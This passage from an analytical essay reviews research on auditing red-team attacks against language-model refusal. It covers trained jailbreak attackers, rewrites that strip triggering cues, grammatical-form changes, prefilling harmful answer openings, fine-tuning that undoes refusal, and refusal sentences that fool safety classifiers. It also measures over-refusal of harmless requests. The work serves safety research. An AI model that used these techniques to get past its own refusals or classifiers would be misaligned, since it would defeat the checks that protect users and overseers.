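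The word itself also probably didn't matter. When Perez and colleagues grouped the 18,444 questions by similarity, one group contained a question about becoming invisible along with questions about stealing something and escaping, having a day without rules, and acting without fear of repercussions. All of them ask what the chatbot would do if it faced no consequences. Other questions led the chatbot to choose invisibility as a superpower, and in the paper's examples of those replies, it talks about spying on people and getting away with things. Of the replies that mentioned invisibility, the judge classed 46% as offensive. Freedom from consequences therefore looks like a better explanation than the word, although the judge may have been quick to flag talk of spying.

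The result also doesn't show a gap in refusal training, because the chatbot had none. It was a pretrained model with instructions and example text placed before the conversation. Perez and colleagues concluded that the chatbot goes along with questionable premises and needs more examples of rejecting them. That is a plausible reading of the prompts. A refusal-trained model could have the same weakness, but this experiment doesn't test that.

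### Sorting prompts into kinds

Half a million questions are too many to read, so the auditor needs a way to summarise them. Perez and colleagues represented each question by the average of its words' embeddings and used an algorithm to sort the questions into 100 clusters. This revealed several kinds of failure besides the questions about consequences, such as the chatbot's vulgar replies when asked about its most embarrassing moments. They clustered the questions from before reinforcement learning, when the attacker still wrote many kinds. In the later questions, "invisible" would have dominated.

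The average of a question's word vectors mostly reflects its topic. Two requests about the same drug, one direct and one framed as a story, would probably be closer together than two stories about different crimes. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know how prompts get past refusal. Clusters of successful prompts also reveal little without failed prompts for comparison. If the auditor clusters both together, a cluster with an unusually high success rate is worth a closer look, even if it is small.

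Perez and colleagues similarly ranked phrases in the attacker's questions by how likely they were to lead to offensive replies. Of the top 100, 35 never occurred in a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, so an auditor who looked only at those conversations would have missed them.

An auditor can also label each prompt with a style from a fixed list. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests while the target learned to resist them. They had another language model sort two attackers' rewrites into 20 categories, such as role-playing, false premises and translation, at 15 points during training. One attacker began as an ordinary instruction-tuned model and came to concentrate on a few styles, especially invented scenarios that call for a decision. The other had first learned from examples of 11 rewriting strategies.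 It moved away from the most common of these and took up styles that were rare or absent in its examples, such as stacking many conditions in one request.

Tracking styles over time shows an auditor which ones the attacker tried and dropped, which a single count at the end would miss. But the target was also changing, so a style that faded may have stopped working only because the target had learned to refuse it. If so, that style is a good candidate for a weakness of the original model. In an audit, the same labelling would be easier to interpret with a fixed target.

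A fixed list misses any cue that nobody put on it, so the prompts that the labelling model marks as "none of these" are worth reading by hand. Some of the 20 categories also overlap. For example, one covers demands for a rigid output template and another covers demands for a data format such as JSON, and a labelling model could easily choose between them inconsistently. People should also label a sample to show which differences between styles are real.

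Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, directly optimise descriptions of query categories. One model writes a category, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Another model writes ordinary user queries that fit it. A scoring model then rates how badly the target's answers break a given principle, for example that an assistant should not support illegal behavior. In one version of the method, reinforcement learning trains only the category writer. The query writer stays fixed, so a category has to elicit violations through ordinarily worded queries.

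The other version keeps the five highest-scoring queries and asks a strong language model what they have in common. It then tries new queries that have only some of those attributes. If queries without one of the attributes score just as well, they enter the top five, and that attribute should drop out of the description. This is a rough test of which attributes matter, because the new queries differ in other ways too.

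With 102,400 queries to the target, both versions found worse violations than random sampling in every setting the team tested. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, often recommended illegal contraband when asked to list items for surviving in prison. Llama-3.1-8B was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a list. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models pick up such links because developers train them on separate datasets, each with its own coincidences. A model that learns to refuse any request containing the word "steal" makes the same kind of mistake.

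These experiments are about an assistant's character, and many of the queries are harmless ones that no model should refuse. The method could also work with refusal, but a model that imitates ordinary users will rarely produce the disguises that a trained attacker finds. The descriptions may also include attributes that have no effect. One winning category for Claude Opus 4.1 specifies exactly ten business ideas with brief descriptions, and there is no obvious reason for the number to matter. Rahn and colleagues scored each category on 16 queries. Because the winner is picked from many categories, its score will be inflated, so an auditor should score it again on new queries.

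All of these methods can confuse what a prompt asks for with how it asks. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nullspace Disentanglement for Red Teaming Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They took about 16,500 prompts that people had written to attack an AI assistant, each rated for how well it had worked. A neural network turned each prompt into lists of numbers, and a linear classifier learned to predict the rating from them. Such a classifier multiplies the numbers by a matrix, and the changes to the numbers that don't affect the result make up the matrix's nullspace. Han and colleagues treated the part of each prompt that lies in the nullspace as its content, and the rest as what makes it succeed.

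They then generated new prompts mostly from the success part. The success rate rose from 47% to 63% on BlenderBot-3B and from 0.5% to 2.6% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and on five of seven targets it was the highest of the methods they compared. When they mixed more of the original prompt back in, the new prompts resembled the originals more and generally succeeded less often. From a few examples, they concluded that success depends on grammar, tone and rhetoric. In one example, a direct request for dangerous instructions became a longer one that also asked how to make sure nobody died.

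The success part is useful for writing attacks, as the numbers show, but it may still carry content. In one of the paper's examples, a request to find a pirated album became a request for a joke about a girl, and the new prompt may have worked because it asked for something else. If people's attacks on some topics earned higher ratings, the classifier would have learned those topics as part of success. The ratings are also for attacks on a different assistant from the seven targets, so the success part cannot reveal what is special about any of them. An auditor could fix both problems by training the classifier on the attacker's own prompts against the target, with successes and failures for the same requests. Even then, a second classifier might find signs of success in the part that the first one ignored.

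### Comparisons that separate the target from the attacker

Comparing successes and failures on the same request also matters for simpler summaries. In this invented example, an attacker uses role-play mostly on requests the target answers easily.

| Style | Successes on easy requests | Successes on hard requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 41 of 100 |
| Technical wording | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

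Role-play looks twice as effective as technical wording overall, but technical wording works better on both kinds of request. An auditor who compares the styles request by request will not mistake role-play for the more effective one.

Successful prompts should be compared only with prompts that the target refused. If the attacker also produced gibberish, comparing successes with all failures would mostly show that fluent prompts work better. The prompts should also come from the same stage of training. An attacker usually fails more at the start, so anything that changes over time, such as prompt length, will otherwise seem related to success.

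If attackers trained with different random seeds all settle on the same style, the cause could be either the target model or the model the attackers were trained from, because all the runs share both.

Changing the attacker's starting model or its instructions helps to tell these apart. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) compared the most frequent keywords in successful prompts from several versions of an attacker. The basic version's keywords were mostly about historical scenarios, while giving the attacker the persona of a red-teaming expert led to a wider range of strategies. An auditor with only the basic version might have concluded that the target was especially vulnerable to historical scenarios. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its first fine-tuning. Rahn and colleagues ran 15 separate searches at a time because the method that keeps the top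 five queries depends so much on where it starts.

A stricter check is to compare two attackers trained from different starting models with the same target and judge. According to the formula, they should yield the same differences in reward between prompts, even if they write those prompts in very different proportions. If they don't, at least one of them is far from the ideal attacker, and its preferences are weak evidence about the target.

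Finally, an auditor can keep the starting model and change the target. If attackers trained with the same β against targets A and B both reached the ideal distribution, then

β · log(p_A(x)/p_B(x)) = r_A(x) − r_B(x) + a constant

Comparing the two attackers cancels out the starting distribution, any style that works equally well on both targets (however often the attackers use it), and any errors that the judge makes equally on both. The remaining differences are specific to one of the targets. In practice, the cancellation is only approximate, so it is safer to replay each attacker's prompts on the other target too, as OpenAI did with nine models for GPT-Red.

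Wen and colleagues tested their trained attacker on five targets, with one rewrite for each of 600 harmful requests. Training raised its success rate from 37% to 58% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 47% to 64% on Mistral-7B, from 25% to 36% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 31% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate fell only against the target that had trained alongside the attacker, from 10.5% to 9%. Much of what the attacker learned therefore works on models from several developers. It probably reflects something common in refusal training, or in how models process requests, more than a cue that only one model learned.

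A fair comparison between targets also has to account for how hard each is to attack. Suppose the untrained attacker succeeds 10% of the time on one target and 0.1% on another, and each prompt either always works or never does. With β = 0.2, the ideal attacker would succeed 94% of the time on the easier target but only 13% on the harder one. Most of its prompts against the harder target would then be failures, in the same relative proportions as before training, so the two sets of prompts would look different even if the same styles worked on both targets. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* recommends choosing β to reach a given success rate, which would make the sets easier to compare.

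### A list of suspects

These comparisons can shorten the list of properties that might explain the attacker's success, but they cannot show that refusal depends on any of them. Some of the remaining properties will be there by chance. If an auditor checks 100 phrases and styles that have no effect, about five will pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing up the list from half of the requests and keeping only the properties that also hold for the other half.

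For each suspected cue, the auditor should record how often the attacker used it before and after training, how well prompts with the cue worked compared with prompts without it on the same requests, and which seeds, starting models and targets it appeared with. The auditor should also list the properties that usually accompany the cue, since any of them could explain the result instead. For example, a question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible combines the word "invisible", a hypothetical form, an invitation to talk about personal wishes, and freedom from consequences. More questions with all four properties cannot show which one matters, so the auditor has to write prompts that have some of the properties and not the others.

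## Testing a suspected cue with controlled edits

A property can be common among successful prompts without affecting refusal. Suppose an attacker's successful requests about theft all use technical wording and never contain the word "steal". They may also be longer than the failed ones, phrased as questions, and set in a workplace. If refusal depends only on "steal", a plainly worded request without it would succeed just as often. Controlled edits can separate the effects of these properties by changing one at a time.

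### Varying harm and wording separately

If a target model refuses a request but answers it after an alarming word is removed, the refusal may have depended on that word, or the edit may have made the request less harmful. A two-by-two design distinguishes these explanations by testing harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the suspected cue. The table shows which of these requests a model would refuse under each of four possible rules.

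| Request | Refuse if "steal" | Refuse if harmful | Refuse if either | Refuse only if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I steal a parked car? | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| How do I drive off in a parked car that belongs to someone else? | help | refuse | refuse | help |
| How do I steal second base in softball? | refuse | help | refuse | help |
| How do I wash a parked car? | help | help | help | help |

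Each rule gives a different pattern. Real models refuse some share of each kind of request, so an auditor has to test many requests of each kind and compare refusal rates. Among harmful requests, the drop in refusal rate without the cue measures what an attacker gains by avoiding it. Among harmless requests, the same drop measures how much over-refusal the cue causes. The auditor should report the two drops separately. For a model that refuses if a request is harmful or has the cue, the drops are 0 and 100 points, and their average of 50 would wrongly suggest that an attacker could exploit the cue.

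### Two results that seem to conflict

Two studies from 2026 tested whether refusal depends on alarming wording, and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that popular collections of harmful requests overuse "triggering cues". These are words with overtly negative connotations, such as "steal", and phrases that sound suspicious in context, such as "without getting caught". They had a language model move each request to an invented setting and imply the harmful aim without these cues. Averaged over ten models, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% before the rewriting and 87.54% after it. On HarmBench the rate was 10.55% before and 79.10% after. A third collection, which they had not used to design the rewriting, gave 3.54% before and 88.06% after. They conclude that triggering cues largely drive refusals.

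Kwon used the two-by-two design and pre-registered it, fixing a list of alarming words and the harm labels before seeing any results. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and Kwon sorted them by whether they contained a listed word. The harmless but alarming requests came from XSTest, a set of requests written to sound dangerous, and the plain harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Each of the four groups had 120 requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful requests, with or without alarming words, as well as 59% of the harmless but alarming requests and 8% of the plain harmless ones.

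A weak effect of wording could be hidden when the model refuses 100% of both harmful groups, because refusal can't go any higher. So Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses only about 63% of ordinary harmful requests. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without them, compared with 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on whether a request is harmful, and slightly on its wording.

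The 7-point difference is uncertain. With 120 requests per group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 19 points. Kwon would have needed roughly 750 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The gap between 59% and 8% on harmless requests is also hard to interpret, because XSTest and Alpaca differ in more than alarming words. Kwon treats it as an upper bound.

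### Why the results may differ

The rewriting changed the setting as well as the wording. A model might refuse a plainly worded request about a real bank but answer the same request about an invented one. Golchin and Wetter measured only the combined effect of both changes, so we can't tell how much of the 84-point rise on AdvBench comes from wording.

Alarming language also means different things in the two studies. Kwon's list consists of single words. The AdvBench requests that contain none of them include one about how best to destroy a boss's car and one to "commit insider trading", which Golchin and Wetter give as an example of a triggering phrase. Kwon's result therefore shows that particular words are hardly needed if the request still states the harm openly. The rewritten requests in *Intent Laundering* only imply the harm, so both results could be true of the same model.

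The *Intent Laundering* result also doesn't show that refusal ignores harm. A model has to infer harm from the text, so even one that refuses every request it recognises as harmful could answer a request whose harm is disguised well enough. Developers would fix such a model by teaching it to recognise disguised harm, while a model that refuses because of particular words needs training data in which those words no longer predict refusal.

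The studies also measured their results differently. Kwon counted stock refusal phrases, while Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 judge the answers, so a refusal rate of 59% in Kwon's test doesn't imply an attack success rate of 41%. Golchin and Wetter counted an answer to an original request as a success if it was unsafe, but an answer to a rewritten request also had to be practical in the real world. This extra condition can only have made the rise look smaller. However, it is hard to judge whether advice about an invented setting would work in the real one. On a sample of 100 answers, pairs of human experts agreed about this only 77% of the time on average, although the judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 94%.

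The rewriting itself seems a likelier explanation than differences in models or data. Kwon's two models have under 2 billion parameters, while Golchin and Wetter tested models up to Gemini 3 Pro. But theirs included Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative of Kwon's Qwen model. The attack success rate against that model rose from 4% to 92% on requests from AdvBench, which Kwon also used.

To settle this, researchers could take one set of harmful requests and write four versions of each, combining alarming or plain wording with a real or invented setting, and pair each version with a harmless counterpart. They should include models from both studies and have one judge record whether the model refused and whether its answer was harmful. If plain wording in a real setting produced most of the rise in attack success, wording would be the main cause, whereas if alarming wording in an invented setting did,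 the main cause would be the setting. If success rose only when both wording and setting changed, either alarming wording or a real setting would be enough to keep the model refusing.

### What smaller edits show

Single-word edits give results between these extremes. *Which Words a Model Fears* replaced one word with a synonym in each harmless prompt that a model had refused. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points. Single words therefore matter, but far less than the full rewriting in *Intent Laundering*. *Which Words a Model Fears* also used the model's internal signals to choose which word to replace, so a word picked at random would probably matter less.

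Adding an unrelated harm word to prompts that all eight models had answered also raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. This is weaker evidence for a cue than it appears, because the added word may have changed what the models understood the request to be. In a related test on Qwen3.5-4B, which added ten words with especially strong internal effects to harmless prompts, nearly 99% of the resulting refusals addressed the added word as part of the request. Replacing a word with a synonym is therefore a cleaner edit than adding one.

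Auditors can't rely on intuition to choose the words, either. The same team picked 24 words in six classes that they expected to lower refusal, such as words suggesting that a request was educational, fictional or authorised. None of the classes lowered refusal reliably, and one raised it.

Grammar can also be a cue. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones, all phrased as commands, and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms without changing its content. Gemma-2-2B refused 100% of the harmful commands and 25% of the harmless ones. In the conditional form, it refused 76% and 8%. The change in form therefore lowered refusal by 24 points for harmful requests and 17 for harmless ones, while harm made a difference of about 70 points in either form. This model's refusals depend on grammatical form as well as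 harm, though to a lesser extent.

Klerings and colleagues also tested 16 larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and gave each ten tries per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the least safe grammatical form than for commands. An auditor who rephrases a command as a question to remove an alarming word could easily mistake the effect of the grammar for the effect of removing the word.

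An auditor can also hold wording nearly fixed and vary harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used 42 pairs of matched harmful and harmless requests and copied parts of the model's internal activations from one request in a pair to the other. In OLMo-3-7B, refusal responded to a narrow harm signal and hardly at all to the model's broader representation of right and wrong. This suggests that harm itself affects refusal, at least in that model. But the experiment can't rule out an effect of wording, because the pairs hold wording nearly fixed.

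### Harmless content that triggers refusal

Kim and Kim planted links between keywords and refusal in the training data. Xue and colleagues looked for links that ordinary safety data creates between refusal and the harmless parts of harmful requests. They call these parts refusal triggers.

To extract the suspected cues, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. They kept a rewrite if GPT-4o answered it and tried again if it didn't. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about getting documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". This edit added reassuring words as well as removing the harm.

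They then made progressively less similar versions of each trigger and tested them on a Llama-3 model that somebody had stripped of its refusals and the team had retrained to refuse. The retrained model refused 71% of the original triggers, up from 4% before retraining. Paraphrasing the triggers while keeping the same people, things and actions left the rate at 71%. Dropping one of these elements lowered it to 64%, and dropping several lowered it to 45%. The cue in this model therefore seems to be harmless subject matter more than exact wording, which an auditor who tested only synonyms would have missed.

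The comparison of hidden states is less convincing. Xue and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model with all the weight on refusals, then recorded its activations at the last token of each query, from layer 15 onward. For each query in Koala, a set of harmless user requests, they found the 5 to 20 triggers with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. The queries the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. But this model refused 95% of the triggers, and activations at the last token may already reflect the coming refusal. Refused queries would then resemble the triggers whatever caused the refusal. Measuring similarity in the model before refusal training would avoid this problem.

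Xue and colleagues' mitigation is better evidence that the triggers cause over-refusal. They replaced the usual general harmless examples, about 22,000 from Alpaca, with 248 examples built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. For the Llama-3 model, refusal on Koala fell from 57% to 21%, but attack success on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. When they built the harmless examples from the versions with one element dropped, refusal on Koala was 55% and attack success was 3.5%. The benefit therefore depended on how closely the harmless examples matched the harmful ones, as one would expect if the triggers were the cause.

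Refusal triggers can't be the whole explanation. The model trained with Alpaca examples also refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. That looks more like a general tendency to refuse anything unfamiliar.

### The same method applied to safety classifiers

The best-supported example of a cue is the refusal phrase, which can make WildGuard label a harmful answer harmless. Both the training data and controlled edits support this. Feng and colleagues found nearly the same imbalance as in WildGuard's data in the training data for GuardReasoner, another family of classifiers, where only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful.

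Adding stock refusal sentences to harmful answers is a cleaner edit than rewording a request, because the harmful content remains and the correct label can't change. In the test, these sentences flipped the verdicts of two GuardReasoner models on 22% and 16% of the answers, less often than they flipped WildGuard's. Neutral sentences flipped the two models' verdicts on 5% and 6%.

The edits also varied in how complete the refusal was. The words "fulfill your request" alone never flipped WildGuard's verdict. "I cannot" flipped it for 5% of answers, the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" for 21%, and the same sentence with an apology for 38%. The classifier seems to respond to the expression of refusal more than to any single word in it.

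Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe answers, such as offers of other help, hardly responded to the refusal sentences. These classifiers also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled. But Feng and colleagues cut the mean rate of flipped verdicts in seven classifiers from 16% to 3% by switching off a small share of internal components, with almost no loss of accuracy on unedited answers.

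A controlled edit may also affect the judge's verdicts. Klerings and colleagues used WildGuard as their judge and checked 120 of its verdicts by hand. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled an answer a refusal when the human labelled it compliance. Their attack success rates may therefore be somewhat too low. If one grammatical form leads to more answers that comply but include an apology, the comparison between forms would also be biased.

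### A checklist for a sound edit

1. Have several people rate how harmful each version of a request is, without knowing which is the original or how the target responded. If the ratings of a pair differ clearly, the edit has changed the harm and the pair can't isolate the cue.

2. Match the versions for length, fluency and grammatical form. When the team behind *Which Words a Model Fears* extracted an internal direction from added harm words, they paired each word with a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden". Fluency matters because a target may fail to give a harmful answer to a clumsy rewrite simply because it misunderstood the request.

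3. Include a placebo edit, meaning a change of similar size to something that shouldn't matter. One of the classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested changed its verdict on 5.6% of harmful answers after a refusal sentence. That would look like a small shortcut if neutral sentences hadn't changed 5.3%.

4. Make the same edit to harmless counterparts that are as close as possible to the harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs that name the same event or institution, where one prompt asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to persuade people. It also puts alarming words into harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive games and "morphine" in academic chemistry.

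5. Choose requests that the target refuses some of the time, and sample several answers to each. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested added words on the 321 of 1,353 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time. The results then apply to borderline requests and may not hold for those that the target always refuses. The auditor should also run the unedited prompts again alongside the edited ones. If the auditor picked the prompts because of their measured refusal rates, those rates will tend to shift toward the average on a second run, even without an edit.

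## Measuring how far into the answer refusal reaches

A model's earlier words influence what it writes next, so whether it refuses can depend on how its answer begins. Edits to the prompt can't isolate this effect, because the model may begin its answer differently for each version of the prompt. An auditor with enough access can instead write the first few tokens of the answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. The request stays the same, so prefilling can't make it less harmful.

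### The first few tokens

In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They tested Llama-2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had refusal training, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Its base model, without that training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they prefilled the base model's answers with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. People who begin by declining seldom go on to help in ordinary text, and the base model had already learned this pattern. Refusal training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few stock openings more likely.

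To see whether it had done only that, they compared the two models' predictions at each position in an answer. Let p be the trained model's probability for the next token and b the base model's. For a request x and an answer y, the per-token KL divergence at position k is

D(k) = Σ p(v | x, y before k) · log[ p(v | x, y before k) / b(v | x, y before k) ]

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. This is the same divergence as in the attacker's training objective, but for one token instead of a whole prompt. Suppose that at the first position the base model gives a 5% probability to starting a refusal and the trained model gives 95%. If everything else counts as one alternative, the divergence is 2.65. If the probabilities ten tokens into a harmful answer are 2% and 4%, it is only 0.008.

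Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between the two models on harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 had written, and found it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The trained model could break off a harmful answer and refuse at any point, so a low divergence in the middle means that training added little tendency to do so. A low divergence in the middle of a refusal would be much weaker evidence of this, since both models would probably continue an apology in similar ways.

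The divergence doesn't show whether the trained model makes the harmful text less likely or just words it differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this by subtracting the trained model's log-probability for each token of a harmful answer from the untrained model's. A positive number means that training made that token less likely.

Prefilling shows what the model does after a harmful start. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully 42% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given 40, so most of the effect comes from the first five tokens. The rate levels off well below 100%, but in some of the remaining cases the model may have failed to give a useful harmful answer rather than refused, since even the base model answered harmfully only 68.6% of the time without prefilling.

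### Why training has little reason to go deeper

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer has probability zero, even if the model would always complete the answer once given that token.

The usual training methods seldom correct this. Supervised fine-tuning would need example answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and people don't naturally write such answers. In reinforcement learning, once a model always opens with a refusal, it no longer writes harmful openings, so training can't penalise what would follow them.

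The size of the training signal also favors early tokens. Supervised fine-tuning raises a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives a refusal opening a probability of 5%, and each later word of the refusal 90% once the opening is there, then 1 − p is 0.95 at the start and 0.10 afterwards. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation leave later positions close to the base model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) treats this weakness as inherent in training on sequences of tokens, whatever the method. That seems too strong, because *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a safety-trained reasoning model that differs from its base model throughout its responses to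 safety-related requests, but only slightly on general ones.

If refusal depends mainly on the opening of the answer, a little further training should undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. That pattern alone doesn't show that the early changes made the attack succeed. But when they repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the success rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty, so the attack depended heavily on changing the opening.

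### Openings in a base model

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) prefilled the opening words of the Olmo-3-7B base model's answers on XSTest, which contains 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. An apologetic opening led the model to refuse requests of both kinds. Two openings with the word "Okay" differed only in punctuation and spacing, but one led to harmful answers to 42.4% of the unsafe requests and the other to 0.2%. In the paper's examples, the safer opening led the model to reason about the request first, while the other led straight to instructions.

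This supports the idea that refusal training can work by selecting behavior the base model already has. It also means that an auditor can't tell whether an opening is agreeable just by reading it, and should test several.

The same researchers showed that training data can create such a cue for mathematical reasoning. After they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data, an opening with "Chicken" raised accuracy on a maths test to 37.2%, from 2.4% with the original data. Their evidence for refusal is weaker. They compared the model's activations after each opening with its activations on training documents. Both "Okay" openings moved the activations toward those for reasoning texts, so the comparison can't explain why only one of the two was safe. Olmo's training data also contains many synthetic reasoning texts, which may make its openings unusually influential.

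Reinforcement learning on maths problems also changed the model's predictions most at the first two positions. An early peak in divergence is therefore not specific to refusal training. An auditor who finds one on harmful requests should plot the same curve for harmless requests before concluding anything about refusal.

### Restoring refusal after a forced opening

Forcing Qwen2.5-1.5B to begin its answers with an agreeable opening cut its refusals from 100% to 3%. To explain why, Kwon read the harm representation at the last token of the prompt. The model processes that token before it reaches the opening, so the opening could not have changed the representation. The measurement showed that the model complied even though its activations clearly marked the requests as harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier that reads harm from the activations gave an average of 0.975 to the prompts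 that the model now complied with, and 0.055 to harmless prompts.

Kwon then added the harm signal back to the activations at different points in the answer, over a window that covered the forced opening and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusals restored |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half (forced opening and about 7 more tokens) | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
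| Onset of the answer only | 9% |
| Generated tokens only, without the forced opening | at most 3% |

The early part of the answer clearly matters most, but the "first half" includes the forced opening, and the last row shows that the signal has little effect elsewhere unless it is also present in that opening. Some of the effect comes from disturbance alone, since in a related test random signals of the same size restored 14% of refusals on average, compared with 48% for the harm signal.

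Kwon tested a richer signal, the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied. Adding it to the early generated tokens restored refusal on 74% of new prompts, compared with 0% for a random signal. Changing the activations at those positions can therefore produce a refusal, but adding the harm signal alone isn't enough.

To find out how the forced opening continues to affect the answer, Kwon interfered with attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Blocking attention from the early generated tokens to the opening raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while removing the same amount of attention to other tokens resulted in 1%. Most of the opening's effect seems to be ordinary text continuation rather than suppression of a refusal mechanism, because the base model, which has had no safety training, was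 also affected. Blocking attention to the opening reduced its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The refusal-trained model moved more of the freed probability to refusal words, with a score of 0.24 against 0.03 for the base model, so training had added a small tendency to refuse.

A successful prefill therefore points more to refusal training having added little resistance at later positions than to the opening having switched off a working safeguard. Kwon ran most of these experiments on one small model and repeated several on Phi-3-mini. In Qwen2.5-7B, 24% of refusals remained after the forced opening, and cutting attention did not clearly restore the rest. The base-model result also held at that size.

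### A safety signal further in

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer harmful openings on a wider range of models. With a 25-token opening, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to under 10% for several open models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

They then interrupted harmful answers with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and let the model continue. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. A simple classifier that read the activations at the inserted marker also told harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, and still flagged nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens. Classifiers that read the last ordinary token did substantially worse.

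The restored refusals suggest that the model can still refuse late in an answer, but that refusal is tied to the start of a turn. The classifier's results are harder to interpret because, after several hundred tokens of harmful instructions, the harm is plain from the text, and a model might represent it without any refusal training. Testing the same classifier on base models would show how much of the signal comes from refusal training. A readable signal also doesn't guarantee a refusal. In a DeepSeek model, the classifier worked almost perfectly, but inserting the marker restored fewer refusals.

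In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) object to generalizing from this kind of evidence. They accept that safety behavior was concentrated in early tokens in the models and attacks Qi and colleagues studied. But they argue that this doesn't show that all safety-trained models share one shallow structure, or that early tokens explain every jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues' results make the pattern look fairly common, since they cover several model families. Still, the objection holds against dividing models into "deep" and "shallow", because Claude Sonnet 4 would count as shallow after 100 harmful tokens and as deep after an inserted marker. An auditor should report how refusal changes with the length and kind of opening instead of labeling the model deep or shallow.

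### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before the final answer, so refusal could depend on the first words of either. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each piece. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed much more often than answers to the same prompt in general, so the written reasoning affects whether these models refuse.

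They next looked at 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. For one request about identity theft, the model complied almost every time when that sentence presented the question as the model's own puzzle, but refused all 15 times when it said that someone was asking. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually. This fits the idea that training determines how far refusal reaches, but the two models differ in many other ways.

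Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They trained a classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, it ranked the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. They also cut the reasoning short and sampled eight final answers from each cut. The eight answers mostly agreed even when only the first 20% of the reasoning was kept.

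The two studies' findings on GPT-OSS-20B seem to conflict, but they come from different sets of prompts. Ri and colleagues tested a broad set, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts whose outcome varied. The prompt could determine the outcome in most cases, and the reasoning could determine it in the rest. Also, when answers generated after cutting the reasoning at the same point agree, that doesn't quite show that the rest of the reasoning would have left them unchanged.

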